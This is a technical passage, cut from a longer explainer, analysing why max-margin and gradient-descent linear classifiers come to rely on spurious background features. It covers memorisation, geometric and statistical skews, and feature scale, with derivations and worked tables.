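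Because convergence is so slow, a classifier that stops training early can retain some of the benefit of reweighting.

Squared loss gives the same result for a different reason. A classifier that fits every label exactly has zero loss on every point, whatever the group weights are. With reweighting, gradient descent started from zero still produces a weight vector that is a linear combination of the training inputs, so it ends at the same minimum-norm interpolator.

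Without noise coordinates, the classifier can't fit every training point, so giving minority examples more weight causes more errors on the majority. With noise coordinates, it can fit every training point, so reweighting no longer involves this tradeoff. Unlike reweighting, removing majority examples changes the max-margin problem, as does a penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

### The limit of many noise coordinates

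The theorem gives a bound for an extreme case. Sagawa and colleagues work with inequalities, but we can find the value of R in less extreme cases by deriving the large-N limit directly from the model.

Fix the training set and let N grow until the noise vectors are orthogonal, each with squared length σ_noise². Let m_i be the margin that point i gets from the two real features alone:

m_i = y_i·(w_core·x_core,i + w_spu·x_spu,i)

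Let c_i = y_i·α_i·σ_noise² be the margin that it gets from memorisation. The squared length of the whole weight vector is then

w_core² + w_spu² + (1/σ_noise²)·Σ c_i²

The max-margin classifier minimises this length subject to m_i + c_i ≥ 1 for every point. For any given real weights, the shortest choice is c_i = 1 − m_i where m_i is below 1, and c_i = 0 elsewhere. Inserting this and multiplying everything by σ_noise²/n leaves a problem in the two real weights only. The max-margin classifier minimises

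(1/n)·Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)² + λ·(w_core² + w_spu²), with λ = σ_noise²/n

The first term is the squared hinge loss, which is zero for points with a margin of at least 1 and otherwise the square of the shortfall. The second term is a ridge penalty, proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Memorisation is no longer a separate part of the problem. Each point's shortfall now measures how much memorisation is needed to bring its margin up to 1.

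The minimum-norm interpolator has to match the labels exactly, so m_i + c_i = 1 for every point. Where the real features give a margin above 1, the noise coordinates have to subtract the excess. The same steps then give

(1/n)·Σ (1 − m_i)² + λ·(w_core² + w_spu²)

This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, on the two real features. The penalty has the same scaling per training point as in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022). The solution of ridge regression on all the inputs approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as the penalty goes to zero. Here the regression uses only the two real features, and the other N inputs have the effect of a positive penalty.

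Statisticians know this effect from ordinary regression. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) reports a theorem that adding q noise features, each with variance λ/q, has the same regularising effect as ridge regression. Its λ corresponds to σ_noise² here, because the ridge penalty it multiplies is added to the sum of the squared errors instead of their average. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) likewise describes noise in a model with many inputs as acting like an extra ridge term.

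The calculation also agrees with an exact formula in Holstege and colleagues. They show that the max-margin classifier on whitened data is the minimum-norm interpolator of the original data, provided that the labels balance and the noise coordinates outnumber the training points. Its weights on the two real features are

(I + CᵀA⁻¹C)⁻¹ · CᵀA⁻¹y

where y is the vector of labels, C holds the two real features of all n points, and A holds the inner products of their noise vectors. (Because they centre the data, their version has a pseudoinverse in place of A⁻¹.) If the noise vectors are orthogonal, A is σ_noise² times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes

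(CᵀC/n + λI)⁻¹ · Cᵀy/n

which is the ridge solution with λ = σ_noise²/n.

The proof also gives the correction for smaller N. When n is large, the effective penalty is about λ·(1 − n/N), which is half of λ when there are twice as many noise coordinates as training points. The limit is therefore accurate for the interpolator when N is only several times n, which is far smaller than the theorem's proof assumes.

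The max-margin classifier and the interpolator have the same real weights if the ridge solution gives no training point a margin above 1 from the real features alone. Otherwise their real weights differ, because the interpolator has to use noise weights to bring the larger margins down to 1. When the core feature is noisy, many points have these larger margins.

### A formula for the reliance ratio

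The ridge problem has a simple solution when n is large enough for the sample averages to be close to those of the training distribution. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(1 + σ_core² + λ)·w_core + γρ·w_spu = 1

γρ·w_core + (γ²(1 + σ_spu²) + λ)·w_spu = γρ

The reliance ratio R = γ·w_spu/w_core is therefore

R = γ²ρ(σ_core² + λ) / (γ²(1 + σ_spu² − ρ²) + λ)

Dividing the top and bottom by γ² makes this easier to interpret:

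R = ρ(σ_core² + λ) / (1 + σ_spu² + λ/γ² − ρ²)

This is the least-squares ratio from the last section with more noise in both features. The penalty acts like extra noise of variance λ in the core feature and λ/γ² in the unscaled spurious feature, so increasing γ reduces the extra noise only in the spurious feature. Since λ = σ_noise²/n, the extra noise in both features also shrinks as the training set grows.

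In the formula, as in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, R rises with the correlation and the core noise and falls with the spurious noise. The formula is exact for the minimum-norm interpolator but only approximate for the max-margin classifier, which minimises the squared hinge loss.

When λ is negligible, R is the same as for least squares on two features with unlimited data. So for squared loss, being able to memorise does not increase the spurious weight beyond what ordinary training produces. It preserves that weight when the minority gets a larger share of the loss.

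### The cost in the running example

With σ_noise² = 1 and 1,000 training pictures, λ is 0.001, so the penalty on the real weights hardly matters and the length of the weight vector depends almost entirely on memorisation. We can therefore compare classifiers by their average squared shortfall, which measures how much memorisation each training picture requires on average.

Suppose first that the classifier uses only the background. With w_spu = 1, every majority picture has a margin of exactly 1, and every minority picture has a margin of −1. The minority shortfall is 2, so the cost is 0.1 · 2² = 0.4. A slightly smaller weight does better. At w_spu = 0.8 the shortfalls are 0.2 and 1.8, and the cost is

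0.9 · 0.2² + 0.1 · 1.8² = 0.36

This is the minimum for a spurious-only classifier, and it equals 1 − ρ².

If the classifier uses only the shape, the margin of a picture is w_core·(1 + z), where z is a standard normal variable. The average squared shortfall is smallest at w_core ≈ 0.68, where it is about 0.46. The spurious-only classifier has a lower minimum, so the conclusion of the two propositions holds in the running example even though their constants don't cover it. The two minima are equal when 1 − ρ² ≈ 0.46, at κ ≈ 0.87.

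Sagawa and colleagues describe the bias as one towards memorising as few points as possible. Counting mistakes gives a slightly different threshold. The core-only rule gets 15.9% of the pictures wrong and the spurious-only rule gets 1 − κ wrong, so they are equal at κ ≈ 0.84. The squared cost favours the background less because a minority picture starts with a clearly negative margin, so it takes more to memorise than a picture whose features give no information about its label.

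The max-margin classifier does better than either by using both features.

| Classifier | w_core | w_spu | Cost per picture | Majority with a shortfall | Minority with a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 100% | 100% |
| Core only | 0.68 | 0 | 0.46 | 68% | 68% |
| Max-margin | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 34% | 98% |

For 1,000 pictures, these values correspond to squared lengths of about 361, 463 and 225. The two real weights contribute less than 1 to each. The max-margin classifier memorises nearly all of the minority pictures to some degree, but does not memorise two thirds of the majority pictures.

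Raising w_spu a little reduces the shortfall on each majority picture and increases it on each minority picture by the same amount. The squared loss therefore stops falling when the total shortfall is equal in both groups. At w_spu = 0 the average shortfall is the same in both groups, but the majority has nine times as many pictures, so its total shortfall is nine times as large, and a positive w_spu reduces the loss.

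The same argument works for any κ above 0.5 as long as some pictures have a shortfall, so the max-margin classifier doesn't switch from one feature to the other at the threshold of 0.87. At κ = 0.75, for instance, the core-only classifier requires much less memorisation than the spurious-only one (0.46 against 0.75), but the max-margin classifier still has R ≈ 0.56 and a minority error of 33%.

In the running example, R is about 1.21 for the max-margin classifier and 2.22 for the minimum-norm interpolator. The next table compares both solutions with those for two features and unlimited data.

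| Training | R, no noise coordinates | Minority error | R, many noise coordinates | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 1.10 | 53.9% | 1.21 | 58.2% |
| Logistic, reweighted | 0 | 15.9% | 1.21 | 58.2% |
| Squared, ordinary | 2.22 | 88.9% | 2.22 | 88.9% |
| Squared, reweighted | 0 | 15.9% | 2.22 | 88.9% |

The 58.2% error is close to the plateau of about 55% in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, which has nearly the same effective noise levels. The table also matches the pattern in their image experiments. Under ordinary training, minority error is high whether or not the model has the capacity to memorise, while under reweighting it is high only when the model has that capacity.

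At the theorem's majority of 2,000 to 1, the same calculation with σ_core² = 1 and no spurious noise gives an R above 60. The max-margin classifier then gets almost every minority picture wrong, so its error rate on them is well above the lower bound of 2/3.

When λ is negligible, this explanation, like the information explanation, needs a noisy core feature. If σ_core = 0, the weights (1, 0) give every picture a margin of 1 and leave nothing to memorise. With γ = 1, no spurious noise and λ = 0.001, the formula then gives R ≈ 0.002. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the core feature may not be the noisier one in other data. They suggest that large models might also fail when an accurate rule based on the core feature exists but requires large weights.

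## Explanation three: skews in the training data

If the shape reading always equals the label, the two explanations so far predict almost no spurious weight. Yet classifiers also fail on tasks where the object in the picture plainly determines the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this failure to the imbalance between majority and minority, which affects gradient descent in two ways:

- **Geometric skew.** Small core weights are enough to fit the few minority examples, while fitting the whole training set takes much larger ones. A classifier that leaves the majority to the background can therefore have a shorter weight vector.
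- **Statistical skew.** The many majority examples dominate the early steps of gradient descent, and those steps put weight on the background. The core weight outgrows it only very slowly.

### Easy-to-learn tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that earlier theories assumed tasks that were hard for the classifier. Some added noise to the core feature, and others made the spurious feature also fully predictive and simpler to learn than the core feature. To exclude both kinds of difficulty, they define a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks by five constraints. The core features can now be a vector with many coordinates, while the spurious feature is still a single number.

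1. The core features determine the label in every environment. Without this constraint, even the most accurate classifier may need the background.
2. The core features have the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise a classifier can fail simply because the test pictures are harder. Suppose the true boundary lies at a shape reading of −0.5, and the training readings are ±2 and ±3. The max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0. If the test readings are −0.4 for cows and −0.6 for camels, it labels every cow a camel.
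3. The core and spurious features are independent given the label. If x_core + x_spu were 1 for every training cow and −1 for every camel, the sum would separate the classes perfectly, and the max-margin classifier would use both features.
4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, +B and −B. This excludes failures that come from many weak cues. Suppose a picture has 784 background pixels, each ±1, and each matches the label 60% of the time independently of the others. Their sum then lies nearly six standard deviations on the label's side of zero, so it is almost never wrong, and the max-margin classifier gives it a large weight.
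5. The classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs, or as a rotation of them. Suppose instead that its two inputs were y and y + s, with s = ±0.5. The second input always has the sign of the label, so the max-margin classifier uses it, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The output is 1.2y + 0.4s, and a large enough change in s at test time reverses the prediction.

The fourth constraint applies only to training, so the background can become stronger at test time. B plays the same role as the scale γ.

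The running example violates the first constraint because its core noise has variance 1. From here on, the example keeps κ = 0.9 and a noiseless background, but the shape never indicates the wrong label.

### The four-point puzzle

The simplest easy-to-learn task sets x_core = y. Every picture is then one of four points, (±1, ±B). The max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that satisfies

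w_core + B·w_spu ≥ 1 (majority)

w_core − B·w_spu ≥ 1 (minority)

Adding the two conditions gives w_core ≥ 1, so the solution is (1, 0), which gives the background zero weight. The majority fraction κ doesn't affect the solution, because extra copies of a point add no new conditions. When the training data was a single cow on grass, gradient descent weighted both features equally, but adding one cow on sand removes the background's weight in the limit.

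The max-margin classifier doesn't fail on these four points. This is puzzling because the points seem to contain everything important about the cow and camel problem: a large majority, a small minority and a background that usually matches the label.

### Geometric skew

The four points lack variation in the core feature. Real cows differ in how easy they are to recognise, and the hardest training picture determines how large the core weight must be. The hardest picture in a majority group of 900 will usually be harder than the hardest in a minority group of 100.

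For example, suppose that the hardest majority picture has a shape reading of 0.2 in the direction of its label, the hardest minority picture has a reading of 1, and B = 1. A core-only classifier needs w_core = 5 to give every picture a margin of at least 1, so its squared length is 25. The max-margin classifier has w_core = 5/3 and w_spu = 2/3, so its squared length is about 3.2. The background supplies two-thirds of the margin on the hardest majority picture. The minority pictures have large enough shape readings for the smaller core weight to overcome the misleading background.

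The classifier can mislabel new pictures of cows on sand. Shape is independent of background given the label, so a new cow on sand can have a reading as low as 0.2, even though no cow on sand in the training data did. The classifier's output for a cow on sand with reading x is (5/3)x − 2/3, which is negative when x is below 0.4. The core-only classifier would label all these cows correctly.

To state this in general, let ‖w_all‖ be the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. Let ‖w_min‖ be the same length for the minority points alone. The geometric skew is the gap between them, and r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ measures it. A small r means a large skew. In its informal version, Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues says that for B = 1 the max-margin classifier satisfies

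1 − 2√r ≤ w_spu ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.04, w_spu must lie between 0.6 and 24. Even the smallest of these weights can cause errors. If a picture has a margin of 1 and its background changes to the misleading one, a spurious weight of 0.6 reduces the margin by 1.2, and the classifier gets the picture wrong. At r = 0.9, the upper bound limits w_spu to 0.11. The lower bound is then −0.90, which doesn't rule out a weight of zero. The lower bound is positive only when r is below 0.25.

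### Where the bounds come from

The lower bound comes from a short weight vector that fits the training data, with core weights 2w_min and spurious weight 1. The background alone gives every majority point a margin of 1. The full theorem defines w_min slightly more strictly, so that the core weights don't lower any majority margin below 1. For every minority point, the core weights contribute at least 2 and the background subtracts 1, leaving a margin of at least 1. The vector's squared length is 4‖w_min‖² + 1.

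Now consider a classifier whose spurious weight is below 1. The background adds at most w_spu to any margin, so the core weights must supply at least 1 − w_spu on every training point. Their length is therefore at least (1 − w_spu)·‖w_all‖. The max-margin vector can't be longer than the one just constructed, which gives

(1 − w_spu)·‖w_all‖ ≤ √(4‖w_min‖² + 1)

When both lengths are large, the 1 under the root is negligible, and w_spu is at least about 1 − 2r. The printed theorem has 1 − 2√r because it omits a square that appears in the proof. The printed bound is valid but weaker than necessary. At r = 0.04, the proof gives 0.92 instead of 0.6, and its bound remains informative up to r = 0.5.

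The upper bound comes from the minority points, where the background lowers every margin by w_spu, so the core weights must have length at least (1 + w_spu)·‖w_min‖. The max-margin vector can't be longer than the core-only one, so (1 + w_spu)·‖w_min‖ ≤ ‖w_all‖, which rearranges to w_spu ≤ 1/r − 1. Comparing the max-margin vector with the constructed vector instead gives an upper bound of about 1 when ‖w_min‖ is large. At r = 0.04, the spurious weight is therefore between roughly 0.92 and 1, a far narrower range than 0.6 to 24. Nagarajan and colleagues say they left the bounds loose to keep the proof simple.

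In the example with readings of 0.2 and 1, r is 0.2. The printed bounds are 0.11 and 4, and the actual weight is 0.67.

### Why the norm grows

Adding a training point can't make the shortest fitting vector shorter, so ‖w_min‖ is never greater than ‖w_all‖. The size of the gap depends on the data. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how the norm grows with the number of training points on image data and took that growth as given. They suspect it occurs because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but they leave the explanation to future work.

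Their guess is easy to check with only one core feature. Suppose its readings are spread evenly between 0 and 2 for cows and between −2 and 0 for camels. The hardest of n pictures typically has a reading of about 2/n in the direction of its label, so the core weight it requires grows in proportion to n. With 900 majority and 100 minority pictures, r is about 100/900, or 0.11.

The norm also grows if the classifier has to memorise each point separately. Its square is then proportional to the number of points, so r is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 in a data set with a 10% minority. In that case the geometric skew is just another description of the extra norm needed for memorisation. But a geometric skew can also arise without memorisation, as in the one-feature example, where the classifier has no noise coordinates with which to memorise points.

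### Evidence from digits and survey data

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They converted each image into 50,000 random nonlinear features, enough to make training sets of up to 6,400 images linearly separable. Then they added one background coordinate of ±100, about a tenth of the length of the feature vector.

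They trained max-margin classifiers at values of κ from 0.5 to 1 and tested them with every background reversed. Test accuracy fell steadily as κ rose. On the digits alone, the norm of the max-margin classifier grew with the number of training images, as the argument requires. Both results also held for two classes of CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

These classifiers had far more features than training images, so this evidence can't separate a geometric skew from memorisation. A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix separates the two better. The task is to distinguish lower from higher levels of obesity using 20 features that describe people's height, weight, gender and habits. One feature records whether a person mainly uses public transport, and in the original data it has almost no correlation with the label. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data classified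 every test point correctly, and its weight on the public transport feature was 0.8% of the length of the weight vector.

The experiment then used a biased training set in which the transport feature matched the label for 581 people and not for 10. The feature's share of the length rose to 12%. Accuracy was 99.5% for test points where the feature matched the label, but 57.2% where it didn't. With 591 training points and only 20 features, the classifier had little capacity to memorise individual people. Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the geometric skew completely. People who use public transport may differ from others in ways that the remaining features record, which would break the independence constraint. Ten people may also be too few to represent the rest of the minority.

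### A positive spurious weight need not cause many errors

Puli and colleagues object that Theorem 1 bounds the spurious weight but not the error. A positive spurious weight causes errors only on new pictures where the background's contribution to the output outweighs the rest. They give an example in which the spurious weight is positive and test accuracy is still 100%.

When the readings are evenly spread, with 900 majority and 100 minority pictures, the hardest readings are about 0.0022 and 0.02 respectively. The max-margin classifier then has w_spu ≈ 0.8, well above the theorem's lower bound of 0.33, but it also has w_core ≈ 90, so the reliance ratio R is only 0.009. It misclassifies a cow on sand only if the picture's reading is below 0.009, which is true of about 0.4% of such pictures, so the background matters for very few pictures other than the training pictures nearest the boundary.

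In the obesity data, by contrast, the spurious share was only 12%, but accuracy was 57%. The error depends mainly on the reliance ratio, so neither w_spu nor its share of the weight vector reliably predicts it. The theorem therefore explains why the max-margin classifier uses the background at all, but we need more information about the data to know whether the classifier will fail badly. Puli and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the spurious feature contributes more than an exact core feature, but only when the spurious feature's scale is large enough.

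The tilted boundary can also affect which data people collect next. In active learning, a method selects the unlabelled examples that seem most useful for a person to label, often those nearest the classifier's boundary. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows a max-margin classifier on one exact core feature and one correlated spurious feature. In a large region far from its boundary, this classifier is confident but wrong. Choosing examples near the boundary misses that region, which contains the examples that would break the correlation. However, the training points lie near a diagonal line, so the two features are dependent even within a class. This violates the independence constraint, so the skew may not be the only cause of the tilt.

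### Statistical skew

In practice, training stops before gradient descent reaches its max-margin limit. On the four points, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that the spurious weight's share seemed to level off well above zero, and at a higher level for larger κ.

We can solve this case exactly for exponential loss with B = 1. Let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, so that training time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The average loss is

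κ·e^(−(w_core + w_spu)) + (1 − κ)·e^(−(w_core − w_spu))

Write m_maj = w_core + w_spu for the majority margin and m_min = w_core − w_spu for the minority margin. Following the gradient from zero weights gives a separate equation for each:

dm_maj/dt = 2κ·e^(−m_maj)

dm_min/dt = 2(1 − κ)·e^(−m_min)

Multiplying the first equation by e^(m_maj) makes its left side the derivative of e^(m_maj), which therefore grows at the constant rate 2κ. The minority equation works the same way. Hence

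m_maj = ln(1 + 2κt) and m_min = ln(1 + 2(1 − κ)t)

Half the sum of the margins is the core weight, and half their difference is the spurious weight:

w_core = ½ ln[(1 + 2κt)(1 + 2(1 − κ)t)]

w_spu = ½ ln[(1 + 2κt)/(1 + 2(1 − κ)t)]

The next table gives the values for κ = 0.9. The last column shows the reliance ratio for squared loss on the same four points, calculated in a similar way.

| Time t | w_core | w_spu | R, exponential loss | R, squared loss |
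|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 | 0 |

Halving R requires roughly squaring the training time t. At the learning rate of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used in their simulation, t = 1,000 takes a million steps and t = 1,000,000 takes a billion.

At the start, all margins are zero, so every example has equal weight in the gradient. The first step is therefore along the average of y·x, which is (1, ρ), and R begins at ρ = 0.8. The spurious weight then keeps growing until the two groups' gradients on it cancel, at ½ ln(κ/(1 − κ)) ≈ 1.10. This is half the log-odds weight from the information explanation, although the background adds no information here.

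In the exact solution, the spurious weight w_spu only rises. R falls because the core weight keeps growing, though only as fast as the logarithm of t. This contradicts Nagarajan and colleagues' description of later gradient steps as slowly getting rid of the spurious weight.

Under squared loss, the weights (1, 0) are optimal because they give all four points a margin of exactly 1, and gradient descent approaches them exponentially fast. The slow decline of R therefore comes from the imbalance combined with a loss that keeps decreasing as margins grow.

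On the four points, the statistical skew alone never causes an error, because the minority margin, ln(1 + 0.2t), is positive for every t above zero. An error requires a stronger background at test time than in training, and at t = 1,000 it must be nearly six times as strong. If the core readings vary, an unusually hard minority picture can also cause an error.

### Bounds for other data sets

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to any easy-to-learn task whose training set has no geometric skew. In the proof, this means that the core features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority of the training set. For exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the background's contribution relative to the core features' satisfies

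Ω( ln[(1 + κ)/(1 + √(κ(1 − κ)))] / ln t ) ≤ B·w_spu/|w_core · x_core| ≤ O( ln[κ/(1 − κ)] / ln t )

Ω and O mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors when t is large. Both bounds are zero at κ = 0.5, rise with κ, and shrink like 1/ln t. The proof follows the same pattern as the four-point solution. Since the core features have the same distribution in both groups, they affect how fast the spurious weight changes but not the level at which it stops, which is ½ ln(κ/(1 − κ)) divided by B. The core weights grow like ln t, by the convergence result of Soudry and colleagues.

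Because of the unknown constants, Theorem 2 doesn't predict a value for R. The appendix has two results for the four points with explicit constants. Theorem 5 covers exponential loss, and for t ≥ 1 it states that

ln[(1 + 2κ)/(3 − 2κ)] / ln(1 + 3t) ≤ w_spu/w_core ≤ ln[κ/(1 − κ)] / ln(1 + 2t)

At κ = 0.9 and t = 1,000, the bounds are 0.11 and 0.29, and the exact value is 0.17. For very large t the upper bound is about twice the exact value.

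Theorem 6 covers logistic loss for large t. Its lower bound is ½ ln[2/(3 − 2κ)]/ln(t + 1), if this is below 1. The paper prints the fraction in the upper bound upside down, which would make the bound negative. The corrected bound is ½ ln[κ/(1 − κ)]/ln(0.5t + 1). At t = 1,000 the bounds are 0.04 and 0.177. Solving the logistic equations numerically gives 0.174, almost the same as for exponential loss, so the choice between these two losses hardly matters.

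Even the corrected upper bound is slightly too low when κ is above about 0.93, because the proof overestimates how fast the core weight grows. For example, at κ = 0.99 and t = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.175 but the true ratio is 0.188. The 1/ln t rate is still correct.

### The duplication experiment

Most real training sets have both skews. To study the statistical skew alone, Nagarajan and colleagues used the fact that duplicating training points doesn't change the max-margin classifier. They took 30,000 digit images and made two versions of each, one with the background that matches the label and one with the opposite background, which gave them a control set of 60,000 images with neither skew. They then added 270,000 copies of the matching images, so that matching images outnumbered the others 10 to 1 in a set of 330,000.

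A small fully connected network trained on the skewed set was less robust than one trained on the control set, both in tests that varied the strength of the background and in tests on the minority alone. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, so the network trained on the skewed set took about 5.5 times as many gradient steps. According to the theory, longer training should reduce reliance on the background, so the extra steps don't explain the network's lower robustness.

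They repeated the experiment on CIFAR10 with a deeper image network. The spurious feature was a set of coloured lines with ten possible patterns, one for each class. They made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, one with each pattern, for a control set of 50,000 images. They then added 405,000 copies of images with the matching pattern to make a skewed set of 455,000. The paper gives the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, but these sizes make it about 9 to 1. The network trained on the skewed set again relied more on the spurious feature than the one trained on the control set.

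The control network on CIFAR10 was not fully robust either, although its training set had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes specific to neural networks. The experiment therefore shows that duplicates alone can increase reliance on the spurious feature, but not that the two skews account for all of that reliance.

They also trained a linear classifier on the obesity data, using two sets of 500 points with majority fractions of 0.75 and 0.85. Each set had the same number of distinct people in the majority and the minority, and duplicated points made the majority larger. The spurious weight's share fell very slowly over 10,000 epochs, and more slowly at 0.85. With their learning rate and batch size, 10,000 epochs correspond to only t ≈ 1,600. On the four points, R would still be 0.08 and 0.12 at that time.

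### Are the two skews necessary?

Nagarajan and colleagues claim that the skews are both necessary and sufficient for failure when linear classifiers are trained by gradient descent on easy-to-learn tasks. They base this claim on the upper bounds, which force w_spu to be zero when r = 1 in Theorem 1 and when κ = 0.5 in Theorem 2. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the two skews "likely" capture every failure of this kind.

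The caution is justified because neither theorem covers finite training on a typical random sample. Theorem 1 describes the limit of infinite training. Theorem 2 describes finite training, but only when the core features have identical distributions in both groups of the training set, a condition that a random sample almost never meets exactly. A third cause seems unlikely in the case the theorems leave out, but the paper doesn't rule one out.

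The claim applies only to these tasks, as the paper states. Each constraint rules out a different way for a classifier to fail. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, contains two kinds of spurious correlation that harm generalisation even when the classes are perfectly balanced across the groups.

### Removing the skews

The two skews need different remedies. Giving minority examples more weight, or sampling them more often, removes the statistical skew. On the four points, the two groups then push w_spu equally in opposite directions from the start, so it stays at zero. Nagarajan and colleagues see this as a theoretical justification for such sampling. Reweighting and resampling don't remove the geometric skew, because they don't change the max-margin classifier. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, makes gradient descent approach the max-margin classifier much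 faster. This helps only if that classifier ignores the background.

The paper's proposed fix for the geometric skew is to multiply the minority margins by a small constant c before maximising the smallest margin. In the example with readings of 0.2 and 1, c = 0.2 makes the two groups equally hard to fit, and the spurious weight is zero. The paper only requires c to be "sufficiently small", but values below 0.2 overcorrect in this example. At c = 0.1 the spurious weight is −0.83, so the classifier treats sand as evidence for a cow. Choosing c well requires knowing r, and the method also needs group labels for the training data.

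Puli and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need group labels. Both skews occur with unequal margins; on the four points, for instance, the majority margin eventually exceeds the minority margin by 2.2. Puli and colleagues prove that if the core feature equals the label and there are fewer input dimensions than training points, a classifier with the same margin on every training point uses only the core feature. They therefore design losses that start to rise again once a margin passes a threshold.

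Equal margins are a less suitable goal when the core feature has the right sign but varies in size, because no linear classifier that uses only the core feature can then give every picture the same margin, and using the background can make the margins more equal. With the evenly spread readings and unlimited data, the least-squares formula gives R ≈ 0.74, and the classifier gets 37% of the minority wrong, compared with about 0.4% for the max-margin classifier on 1,000 pictures. The variation that creates the geometric skew can therefore do much more harm through squared loss than through margin maximization.

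Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, interpret several existing robustness methods as solutions to one skew or the other. They tested these methods on image data and found that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations, so balancing the labelled groups can leave part of the skew in place. Skews may also affect methods that look for features with a stable relation to the label. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) lists geometric skews among the conditions under which one such method, the invariant risk minimisation of Arjovsky and colleagues, fails.

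Whitening the inputs doesn't remove these skews, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, because it corrects for the scale of the features.

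## Explanation four: the spurious feature has the larger scale

A feature's units also affect how much a classifier uses it, because gradient descent favours short weight vectors. Multiplying the background reading by γ = 5 adds no information, but a fifth of the original weight then has the same effect and contributes only 1/25 as much to the weight vector's squared length.

The example of a single cow on grass from the first section shows this. With x_core = 1 and x_spu = 5, gradient descent moves the weights from zero along (1, 5) and stops at (1/26, 5/26). The background then supplies 25/26 of the output, compared with half when γ = 1.

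### Weight length and variance

Holstege and colleagues derive a general version of this preference for the max-margin classifier. The eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue ℓ_k is the variance of the data along direction k. A weight of size b along that direction gives the output a variance of v_k² = ℓ_k·b², so the squared length of the whole weight vector is

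‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/ℓ_k

The max-margin classifier minimises this sum, so it favours directions with large eigenvalues, where the same variation in output adds less to the sum. The same sum appears in logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Holstege and colleagues call this preference a simplicity bias, where a "simple" feature is one with a large eigenvalue.

Suppose the core feature is exact, κ = 0.9 and γ = 5. The two real features then have eigenvalues of about 25.6 and 0.35, and the direction with the larger eigenvalue is almost purely background. A core-only classifier gets about a third of its output variance from the direction with the smaller eigenvalue, but 97% of its weight vector's squared length lies along that direction.

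Memorising training points also adds to the squared norm of the weights. When there are many more noise coordinates than training points, the noise directions have eigenvalues of about σ_noise²/n, which is the effective ridge λ. A squared contribution of 1 to the output therefore requires a squared norm of 1 through the core feature, 1/γ² through the spurious feature and 1/λ through memorisation. The trained classifier uses the combination with the smallest total squared norm that gives every training point a margin of at least 1.

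### Scale matters only when memorising is cheap

With no noise in either real feature, the formula for R from the section on memorisation becomes

R = ρλ / (1 − ρ² + λ/γ²)

It is exact for the max-margin classifier here, because the real features never give a training point a margin above 1. The table uses ρ = 0.8. The value λ = 0.4 corresponds to Holstege and colleagues' synthetic test, which has σ_noise = 20 and 1,000 training points.

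| Scale γ | R at λ = 0.4 | R at λ = 0.04 | R at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The scale makes a large difference at λ = 0.4 but almost none at λ = 0.001. When memorising requires large weights, the classifier accepts the core weight it needs and memorises almost nothing, however small the spurious weight could be. If the core feature is noisy, R approaches the least-squares value as λ goes to zero, and that value doesn't depend on γ either.

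R also has an upper limit, ρλ/(1 − ρ²), which it approaches as γ grows. The limit is 0.89 at λ = 0.4, and R cannot exceed 1 at any scale unless λ exceeds 0.45. At R = 0.85 the average minority picture still has a positive margin of only 0.07, so a small contribution from the noise coordinates can reverse the prediction.

This helps explain why Hermann and colleagues found so little bias in linear models, since their inputs had no noise coordinates and λ was effectively zero. They also prove that scale creates no bias in wide two-layer linear networks if the features have little noise.

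### Gradient descent learns the larger feature first

Scale also affects the path of gradient descent. The first step from zero is along (1, γρ), so R starts at γ²ρ, which is 20 for γ = 5. Under squared loss, the error along each eigenvector then shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so here gradient descent learns the direction dominated by the background 73 times as fast as the other. Once gradient descent has fitted that direction, R is about 31, and R falls to zero only as the slower direction is fitted too.

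Group sizes can create the same difference in speed when both features have the same units. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that, for linear networks trained on Gaussian clusters, the eigenvalue for each direction is the average variance within the clusters plus a term that grows with the share of the data in clusters along that direction. In the two-feature model with γ = 1, that term is 1.8 along (1, 1), where the majority lies, and 0.2 along (1, −1), where the minority lies. Without noise, gradient descent therefore learns the majority direction nine times as fast as the minority direction.

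### When the shortcut beats a perfect core feature

Puli and colleagues prove that a large scale can make the max-margin classifier depend more on the spurious feature than on a core feature that equals the label. Their noise coordinates have variance 1 each, so σ_noise² grows with the number of inputs. Let k be the number of minority training points and d the total number of inputs. For constants C₁ and C₂ and large enough n, the theorem requires

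- k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁·k·ln(3n)
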